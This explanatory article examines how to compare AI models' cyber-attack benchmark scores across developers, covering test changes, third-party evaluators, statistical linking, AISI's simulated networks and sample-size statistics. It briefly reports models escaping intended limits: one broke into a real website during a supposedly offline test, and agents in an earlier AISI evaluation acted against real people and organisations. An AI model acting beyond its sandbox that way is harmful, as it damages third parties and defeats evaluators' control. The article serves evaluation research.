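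Rerunning at least one old model on the new test would show how much the change in the test affected scores. Vals AI, which publishes its own cyber benchmark, replaced its first scores with results from new runs after it took the tasks offline and hardened the grader.

Running only a subset of a benchmark causes a similar problem. If a model solves 17 of the 34 CVE-Bench environments that OpenAI runs, its score is 50%, but on the full set of 40 it could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench combines some of the public tasks with private ones of its own. Cybench's public leaderboard uses 40 puzzles, Anthropic uses 35, and the study by Kouremetis and colleagues uses 23. Developers may have good practical reasons for leaving tasks out (Anthropic cites its infrastructure), but they should name the tasks they ran so that rivals can report results on the same ones.

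Keeping a test secret doesn't stop its owner from tuning a model to it, either. A developer can run its internal test after every change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score. This can inflate the result even if the model never trains on the tasks. A rival's model, which nobody tuned to that test, would start at a disadvantage even if the developer ran both models with the same tools and budget.

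Internal tests are most informative about a developer's own progress. Anthropic has an internal benchmark in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. If the tasks, harness and budget stayed the same, these results are good evidence that Anthropic's models improved at this work between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is small, so readers would need to know the number of tasks to judge whether it could be due to chance.

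These scores don't show how capable OpenAI's models are, and even the size of the gain can't be compared with a gain on another developer's test. Suppose a rival's model rose from 20% to 40% on the rival's own test. That is about as many points as Anthropic gained from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but the same improvement in ability can add 20 points on one test and 2 on another, depending on how many tasks the new model can only just solve.

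### Letting someone else hold the tasks

Running both developers' models on one private test removes most of these differences. But a developer running the test itself would still have tuned its own model to it, and would probably lack full access to the rival's model. It would also have to send its secret tasks to the rival's servers. A third party is better placed to hold the tasks, because then no developer can see them in advance or change them between releases.

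Roughly speaking, Irregular builds *CyScenarioBench* by studying real attacks, working out what decisions the attackers faced and creating new simulated networks that pose similar decisions. Some include simulated employees whom the agent may try to deceive. The agent has to carry out a whole operation, and the score is the share of runs it completes in one attempt. The scenarios aren't copies of published puzzles, and Irregular doesn't release them.

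Several developers publish their scores, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the numbers are comparable across companies.

| Model | Developer | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |

Unlike an internal test, this supports the claim that Anthropic's recent models are better at these operations than Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro. It doesn't rank the companies, because Gemini 3 Pro is an older model. It also doesn't rank Muse Spark against Gemini 3 Pro, because the test is too hard for both.

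Readers still have to trust the third party. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, which were supposed to run offline, could reach the internet (Willison, 2026). In one of them the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. A table of scores would not have revealed the fault. Irregular also partners with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it access to their models but means it is not fully independent. METR's evaluation of Sol had a similar limit, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

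An audit with held-out tasks would give outsiders something to check. CAISI suggests that evaluators share the records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. An auditor could go further by splitting a test at random, publishing one half and later running every model on both. The scores here are invented:

| | Published half | Held-out half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | −20 |
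| Model B | 70% | 65% | −5 |

A random split makes the halves about equally hard, so model A's larger drop suggests that it had seen the published tasks or that its developer had tuned it to them. Model B is ahead on the held-out half. This pattern could easily be due to chance with 20 tasks in each half, but probably not with 300.

Held-out tasks eventually go stale, particularly if they use real software whose flaws other people may find. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a newer benchmark that tests agents on current phones, databases and other real systems, addresses this by using a dated snapshot of every system and objective. Even then, Irregular says that a June run of one model isn't comparable with a September run of another on the same snapshot, because the flaws may have become public in between, so rival models have to be tested at the same time.

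### Linking tests that share some models

Often nobody has run two rival models on the same test. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of BountyBench results for 10 models on 24 tasks, with only 28% of the cells filled. Statistical linking uses results from models run on several tests to estimate the tests' relative difficulty, then places every model on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's version.

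In this invented example, developer A has run its new model only on test X, and developer B has run its new model only on test Y. Two older models have results on both tests.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Old model 2 | 67% | 33% |
| A's new model | 80% | not run |
| B's new model | not run | 67% |

A's published score is higher, but the old models did much worse on test Y than on test X, so Y must be harder. The method measures how much harder using odds, because percentages can't go above 100, which makes them awkward for this purpose. Old model 1 has odds of 1 to 1 on X and 1 to 4 on Y. Old model 2 has odds of 2 to 1 on X and 1 to 2 on Y. Each model's odds on Y are a quarter of its odds on X.

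B's model has odds of 2 to 1 on test Y. Multiplying by four gives 8 to 1 on test X, or a predicted score of 89%. A's model has 80%, so linking the tests puts B's model ahead.

The same reasoning fits in one formula, if each extra point of capability doubles the odds of success:

```
score = 1 / (1 + 2^(difficulty − capability))
```

Setting test X's difficulty at 0 makes test Y's difficulty 2. The old models then have capabilities of 0 and 1, A's new model has 2, and B's has 3. Real scores never fit exactly, so a computer looks for the difficulties and capabilities that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI's method also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

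The result depends heavily on the old models' scores. Suppose whoever ran test Y gave the old models a poor harness, and with a good one they would have scored 33% and 50%. Their odds of success on Y would then be lower than on X by a factor of only two. B's odds of 2 to 1 on Y would convert to 4 to 1 on X, and the two new models would tie at 80%.

### How Epoch AI built its Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI applied a modified version of this method to security in June 2026 and called the result the Cyber-ECI, after its general Epoch Capabilities Index. It went through four steps:

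1. It collected scores from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development. It kept the results from OpenAI's original and refactored puzzles apart.
2. It adjusted for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym scores, for example, became shares of the roughly 584 flaws it considered exploitable.
3. It combined the adjusted scores into one capability number for each model.
4. It plotted those numbers against time, drew a straight trend line from early 2025, and measured how many months ahead of the line each model was.

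This last step produced the 7-month lead of Mythos Preview's April version, meaning that a model this capable would have appeared about 7 months later at the usual rate of progress. Much of the lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's test on smart contracts. Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100% on the last of these, an internal benchmark, based on a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

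The index is the best available way to place rival developers' models on one scale, because it draws on internal, public and third-party tests and doesn't depend on any one of them. But it relies on several assumptions:

- One number can describe cyber ability. A model that is excellent at web attacks and poor at browser exploits gets a middling number that describes neither.
- Each test was equally hard for every model that took it. Counting the best of eight attempts does no harm if every model gets eight, since the test simply looks easier. Giving models different harnesses or budgets does break the assumption, and in ExploitGym each developer's models ran in that developer's own harness.
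- No model had an unusual advantage from memory or cheating. Linking can't remove an inflated score, though a model that does far better on old public tests than its other results predict deserves suspicion.
- Missing scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how good they were. Developers choose which results to publish, so this is doubtful. The bias can also go the other way. Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on the Cooling Tower network because AISI hadn't published an average score for it.
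- The ceilings are roughly right. Epoch AI found that any ceiling of 50% or more for ExploitGym gave similar results.
- Progress would otherwise have followed a straight line. A steeper trend would turn the same lead in capability into fewer months.

The published 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but the true lead could still fall outside it if these assumptions are wrong. Epoch AI could test some of the assumptions by hiding one known score at a time, predicting it from the rest and publishing the prediction errors. If the predictions were consistently too low for developers' own models on their internal tests, that would be a sign of tuning or selective reporting, and the index could give those tests less weight.

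## What do outside tests under one protocol show?

When one outside body gives several developers' models the same tasks, tools and budget, most of the mismatches between published scores disappear. Government institutes and private companies ran a few such tests in 2025 and 2026. The rankings differ, partly because the tests cover different skills and partly because most testers ran each model too few times to distinguish models of similar strength.

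### Ten attempts each on The Last Ones

AISI's simulated networks come closest to a shared protocol for rival frontier models. In The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database inside a company's network, which takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. The agent works in a standard harness with Kali Linux's hacking tools, as McFadyen and colleagues describe, and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, and no one defends the network.

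In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The table combines the counts in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* with those in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
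| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, but ten attempts each can't establish that it is better at the task. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally good models. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, every way of distributing those nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely:

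```
ways to place 9 successes among 20 attempts      = 167,960
ways that give Mythos Preview 6 or more of them  =  31,060
p = 2 × 31,060 / 167,960                         ≈ 0.37
```

The factor of two is there to include equally large gaps in GPT-5.5's favour. Two equally good models would differ this much 37% of the time, and researchers usually claim a difference only when that figure is below 5%. Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes to GPT-5.5's three to meet that threshold.

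Each model's plausible success rates also span a wide range. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for small samples, is about 31–83% for Mythos Preview and 11–60% for GPT-5.5. Because these ranges overlap, GPT-5.5 could be the better of the two at this task.

The Cooling Tower results are also inconclusive. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts there and GPT-5.5 in none, which gives a p-value of 0.21 if GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts. Mythos Preview is probably the stronger attacker, since it did better on both networks and was far ahead on ExploitBench, but most of the evidence for this comes from ExploitBench.

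It is also unclear which OpenAI model AISI ran. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts in an earlier AISI result, but a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* labels the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber. The extra success may come from a different version, new attempts or a change in scoring.

### How many attempts would be enough?

Suppose the true success rates really are 60% and 30%. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the number of attempts per model would have to be roughly:

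```
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)²
  ≈ 42
```

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Fisher's test is slightly stricter than this formula assumes, so nearly 50 attempts per model would be safer. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 50% would take about 400 attempts per model.

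Fifty attempts are affordable with most models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one attempt with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the Opus price, fifty attempts would cost about $4,250 and four hundred about $34,000, which is a lot to pay to distinguish two nearly equal models.

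AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says "keeps running where uncertainty is high" and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This should save money when one model is far ahead. However, testers shouldn't keep adding attempts until the p-value drops below 5%, because each extra check of the results raises the chance of a false lead.

Testers can also learn more from each attempt by recording partial progress. A pass-or-fail count scores an agent that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 3, but AISI also records progress through nine milestones. Average progress can distinguish between models that never finish, though it is less useful if a single hard step stops nearly every model.

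Repeated attempts at one network don't show how the models would do on another, so a tester also needs more tasks. AISI's set of expert-level hacking puzzles includes multiple tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on it and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. All four percentages are consistent with 21 puzzles attempted five times each. If that was the setup, the top two models differed by three successes out of 105 attempts each.

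Repeating a puzzle five times gives less information than trying five different puzzles. If the attempts were fully independent, the standard error of GPT-5.5's score would be about 4.5 points. If it either always or never solved a given puzzle, the standard error would be about 10 points, because the sample would effectively be 21 puzzles. The true figure is somewhere in between.

### Zero Energy

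In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder network it built over five months with the security company SpecterOps. The agent starts on a machine but has no login for the network's systems. It must recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the administrator of the research department's Windows network. AISI did not plant a route to this goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

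Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

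An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a p-value of 0.002.

This result depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

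Both Astra models solved the network every time, so success rates can't be used to rank them. GPT-6.2 Astra looks much more efficient in time and money. The cost ratio of about 2.6 is probably the better guide, because running time also depends on the speed of OpenAI's servers, and AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* makes clear. The median run took almost three times as long. Several headlines said that the model took five hours, which is true only of the fastest run.

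AISI's caveats mostly concern how far the result applies to real companies. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on each machine, but no security team to respond to alarms. The software lacked the latest patches, and AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

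The most awkward caveat is that the router was misconfigured, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. The models still had no passwords, but they could skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test.

Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI gave them no internet access, and it thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for this network, but not for a company whose security team is watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results give no evidence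 that a model could evade a capable team.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far published results from this test only for OpenAI's models, so the test can't support the same article's claim that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI plans to correct the router and add a second starting position in the next version, which would in effect make it a new test. AISI would then have to rerun the Astra models to compare them with an Anthropic model on that version.

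Internet access may also differ between AISI's own tests. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that AISI then introduced. A model tested after that change may have had fewer tools than one tested before it.

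### Government tests of American and Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published several comparisons of American and Chinese models. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that GPT-5 scored 74% on the Cybench puzzles and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. If CAISI used all 40 puzzles, the 34-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Cheating can't explain it either, since CAISI later identified cheated successes in only 0.3% of its Cybench records.

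CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. The model that led on Cybench was GPT-5, so the two findings don't show that one American model was both much better and cheaper. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because its performance was close to DeepSeek's, which is a sensible way to compare costs. But the average covers 13 benchmarks in several fields, so it doesn't show what a hacking task costs with either model.

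A few months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested its successor together and published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results for ExploitBench and The Last Ones:

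| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws used to run the agent's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The comparison is good evidence of the models' maximum capability. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the tasks, so refusals shouldn't have distorted the scores much. The difference between 20 flaws and none is far too large to be due to chance.

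On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. One success against six gives a p-value of about 0.06, and one against seven gives 0.02. Picking the best of several closed models after seeing the results makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The averages are more convincing, because Kimi K3 typically got about halfway through the attack.

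AISI also estimates how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a longer task with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the gap was about seven months. Task length and token budget both differed between the two tests, so the results can't show which widened the gap. AISI also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

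### Vals AI's two company networks

Vals AI published a comparison in November 2026 that put an open model much closer to a restricted one. In one of the test's two scenarios, the agent had to break into a company's network through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network to reach another's.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which Vals AI used through the restricted Daybreak programme, met about 81% of the objectives, and DeepSeek's open model met 73%. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

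GPT-6 Sol's 81% and DeepSeek's 73% are averages over the two tests, according to The Geek's Russian report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the harder scenario, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). If the tests count equally, the scores in the easier scenario must have been about 75% for GPT-6 Sol and 78% for DeepSeek, which would put DeepSeek slightly ahead there.

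Even the gap of six objectives could be due to chance. If the 31 objectives were independent, the p-value would be about 0.13. They probably provide less information than 31 independent objectives would, because an agent that can't get into the second company's network misses every objective inside it.

Vals AI tested both models on the same networks but did not equalize spending. At these prices, a user could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the cost of one with GPT-6 Sol. The extra attempts could close the gap in results unless DeepSeek gets stuck at the same point each time. A test with equal total spending would show whether it gets stuck this way, which would help judge whether restricting access to the strongest models keeps this capability from criminals.

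### A Security's web applications

The Israeli company A Security published a test on 23 November 2026 in which two open models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, a program generated new web applications with known flaws and realistic defences, so no model could have seen them in training. Each model then used A Security's own four-agent system to investigate the same 100 leads three times.

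| Model | Flaws found per run | Found at least once in three runs | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |

(DeepSeek's three-run figure is an inference. It found 93% in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find everything.)

Each application contained 14 flaws, so a model that found 13 scored 93% and one that found 12 scored 86%. The top three models therefore seem to have been about one flaw apart, and their order depends on whether you count one run or three. The result shows that cheap open models can do this work about as well as some closed ones, but not that DeepSeek is better at it than Gemini.

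The cost figures need even more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85 per confirmed flaw, 39 times as much as DeepSeek. A Security counted only the cost of the four agents that tried to exploit the leads. It left out the cost of finding the leads, using a browser, writing reports and consulting an "advisor", whose set-up varied between runs. If those items added $10 per flaw for every model, the ratio would fall to about four. A Security also calculated GLM-5.3's cost from the official price list, but used recorded spending for the other models.

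The protocol wasn't quite the same for every model, either. DeepSeek's earlier runs went through another provider and often fell back to substitutes, so A Security used one fixed provider for the runs it reported. That was reasonable, but a tester should report whether it looked for similar problems with the other models.

A Security also has a commercial interest in the result. Cheap models that work well inside its system make that system more attractive. The company also chose the leads, the harness and the accounting. Other companies could check the ranking fairly easily, because the program that generates the applications is open source.

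### Why the rankings differ

GLM-5.3 matches some closed models on two tests and is far behind on a third. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the results in the last two rows of this table. Anthropic is itself a developer, so I include its test only for contrast.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| A Security, web applications | 86% of flaws per run | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% |
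| Anthropic, exploits for software flaws | 12% of attempts | Mythos, 14% |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a different set |

The length of the task probably explains much of this. If a model completes each step of an attack with 99% reliability and can't retry, it will finish all 32 steps 72% of the time. With 97% reliability, it will finish 38% of the time. A difference of two percentage points on each step becomes 34 points on the whole attack. Real agents can retry, which shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it.

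Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this pattern. Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on its short tests of network attacks, and they scored 52% and 51% on evading detection. On Zero Energy, Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. By contrast, every model in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* solved the same nine of ten tasks, so only cost separates them.

Access and harness also differ between these tests. AISI switched safeguards off, while Vals AI used a restricted service. If A Security ran the ordinary public version of Sol, refusals may have lowered the model's score and raised its cost per flaw. AISI's simple harness may suit some models less well than a team of four agents would. Because task, harness, access and budget all change at once between tests, nobody can yet say how much each contributes to the different results.

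None of these tests measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in source code. An agent can cross a company's network using stolen passwords and badly configured servers without reading a large program, A Security's agents started from leads, and ExploitBench supplies the patch for every flaw. The tests don't measure how well a model repairs flaws either, so a company that wants its own code checked and fixed could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on AISI's rankings. Echo's comparison is closer to measuring how well models find flaws, and PatchBench is closer to measuring how well they fix them.

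## What can be concluded when developers used different protocols?

Some claims about a model do not require the tests to match, while a difference in time limits alone is enough to undermine others. Readers comparing two mismatched results should therefore start with the claim and work out which test conditions must be the same.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | One verified success |
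| It scores at least this much | Sound tasks, a sound grader, and a model that hadn't seen the answers |
| It beats its predecessor | Both models in the same set-up, usually at the same developer |
| It beats a rival | Both models in the same set-up, or the winner in a stricter one |
| It is some multiple better | Both models in the same set-up, and a scale on which ratios mean something |

### One success and a minimum score

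A single verified success shows that a model can do something, whatever its tools and budget, but the claim has to match what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the result supported only a claim about a weakened browser. After another 12 hours, Astra broke the public release too, which supported a claim about the browser with its full protections. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, but the experts watching it gave it no ideas.

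Treating a score as a minimum requires care, because a score can also be too high. AISI called its Zero Energy results a floor, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated Astra's 100% score on OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that. The 100% is therefore a poor guide to how Astra would do on flaws it has never seen. On a second set, which OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra still ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

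Minimum scores alone don't show which of two models is more capable. Even if model A scores at least 48% and model B at least 17%, B might reach 60% in a better set-up.

### How a successor scored less than its predecessor

ExploitGym has the longest series of published scores from different testers. OpenAI's June scores come from VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. Its November scores come from Help Net Security and from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

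| Tester and month (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors, May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| Benchmark's authors, May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| OpenAI, June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| OpenAI, June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| OpenAI, November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| OpenAI, November | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| OpenAI, November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym in November, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it replaced. The most likely explanation for the lower score is that the test changed. At the August launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, but by November it had moved to a "new internal implementation" with tighter isolation. If the newer model was still ahead in the November set-up, GPT-5.5-Cyber would have scored below 32.1%, so the change lowered its score by more than seven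 points.

OpenAI's gain since GPT-5.5-Cyber was probably more than 16 points in a single set-up, but subtracting June's 39.5% from November's 48.5% gives only nine. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may differ from those it published at launch. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same document, preferably the newest.

The November gap of 16.4 points between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber is good evidence of progress if OpenAI ran both models the same way. With about 870 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. But even a fair comparison with a predecessor can depend on the budget. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI raised the turn limit from 300 to 600.

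### Beating a rival from the harder position

Two models tested under different set-ups can still be ranked if the higher-scoring model had the harder set-up. For example, developer A's model ranks above developer B's if A's scores 40% with one two-hour attempt per task and B's scores 34% with three six-hour attempts per task, on the same 1,000 tasks with the same grader.

| | Strict set-up (one attempt, two hours) | Generous set-up (three attempts, six hours) |
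|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% (published) | At least 40% |
| Model B | At most 34% | 34% (published) |

If extra time and attempts never hurt, A would score at least 40% in B's set-up, and B would score at most 34% in A's. Model A therefore wins in both columns by at least six points. Using f for the score, as before, the argument fits on one line:

```
f(A, generous) ≥ f(A, strict) > f(B, generous) ≥ f(B, strict)
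```

The middle step follows from the published scores, and the other two follow from the assumption. The result also holds for every set-up between these two set-ups, such as two attempts of four hours, so the models' capability curves can't cross in that range. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Now suppose A had the generous set-up and B the strict one, with the same published scores. A would score at most 40% in the strict set-up, where B scores 34%. B would score at least 34% in the generous one, where A scores 40%. Either model could score higher in either set-up, so the results don't rank them.

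In practice, one set-up is often stricter in some ways and more lenient in others. If A had less time than B but received a hint, neither set-up is stricter overall. A's developer could rerun its model without the hint. If A still scored 36%, the argument would apply again, though A's lead would be only two points.

### When more help lowers a score

The assumption that more never hurts is safe for some differences and unsafe for others.

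Raising a limit almost never lowers a score. An attempt that succeeds within two hours would also have succeeded under a six-hour limit, unless the agent knows the limit and paces itself differently. Extra attempts also can't lower the share of tasks solved at least once.

The assumption that extra help never lowers a model's score often fails for prompts and harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did worse on ExploitBench with automatic nudges than without them. A higher reasoning setting may not help every model either. Wang and colleagues ran most models at their highest setting on ExploitGym but made an exception for Claude Opus 4.7, which often ended its attempts early.

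Extra tools can also lower a model's score if the grader accepts only one route. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 reached the secret flag on 210 tasks, but 90 didn't count because it had broken in through a different flaw from the one assigned. A tool that made other flaws easier to find could lead to more break-ins but fewer that count.

A six-point lead is therefore fairly reliable if the only difference in protocol is that the lower-scoring model had more time. If that model also had a richer harness, someone needs to check that the harness helped it.

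### GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos Preview, line by line

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, 2.8 times Mythos Preview's 17.5%, so a journalist could easily describe it as nearly three times as good at writing exploits. The table compares the test conditions in the ExploitGym paper with those in OpenAI's September system card, which describes OpenAI's testing most fully. The comparison assumes OpenAI kept the same conditions in November.

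| Condition | Benchmark's authors, May | OpenAI, September | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 898 | 869 | Nearly |
| Material supplied | Code, description, input that triggers the flaw | The same | Apparently |
| Network | Filtered, with software downloads allowed | Offline, no downloads | No, OpenAI's is stricter |
| Defences | Off | Not stated, probably off | Probably |
| Budget | Two hours | No time limit, a token cap of unstated size | No, OpenAI's is probably more generous |
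| Attempts per task | One | Not stated | Unknown |
| Judge | Claude alone for Mythos Preview | An unnamed AI agent | Unknown |

The difference in tasks can't explain much of the gap. OpenAI's version has 29 fewer tasks than the paper's: 18 fewer on ordinary programs, four fewer on the V8 browser engine and seven fewer on the Linux kernel. If the two sets are otherwise identical, Mythos Preview's score on OpenAI's version would be 14.7% if it had solved all 29 of the missing tasks and 18.1% if it had solved none.

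A difference in defences would affect the results far more. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with standard protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. OpenAI probably left the protections off, as Wang and colleagues originally did. In August, OpenAI described ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym partly because protections such as the V8 sandbox stay on in ExploitBench.

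The time limit probably explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the authors' tasks, or about 323. In OpenAI's June run, the same model scored 25.95%. That matches 233 successes on 898 tasks, 113 more than the authors found. If OpenAI set no time limit in June either, about a third of the timed-out attempts would have had to succeed for the extra time to explain the whole increase.

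The number of attempts is harder to work out, but a score of 48.5% can't come from one attempt at each of 869 tasks, because 421 successes give 48.4% and 422 give 48.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts, which wouldn't favour its model. It may also have used a different number of tasks, or estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which would raise its model's score.

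An AI judge decides whether an exploit used the assigned flaw. When two such judges were checked against human experts on 58 attempts, the Codex judge agreed with the experts every time, but the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count. Even at the top of the 95% interval for the error rate, about 23%, Mythos Preview would lose about 20 successes and still have about 137, compared with GPT-5.5's 120.

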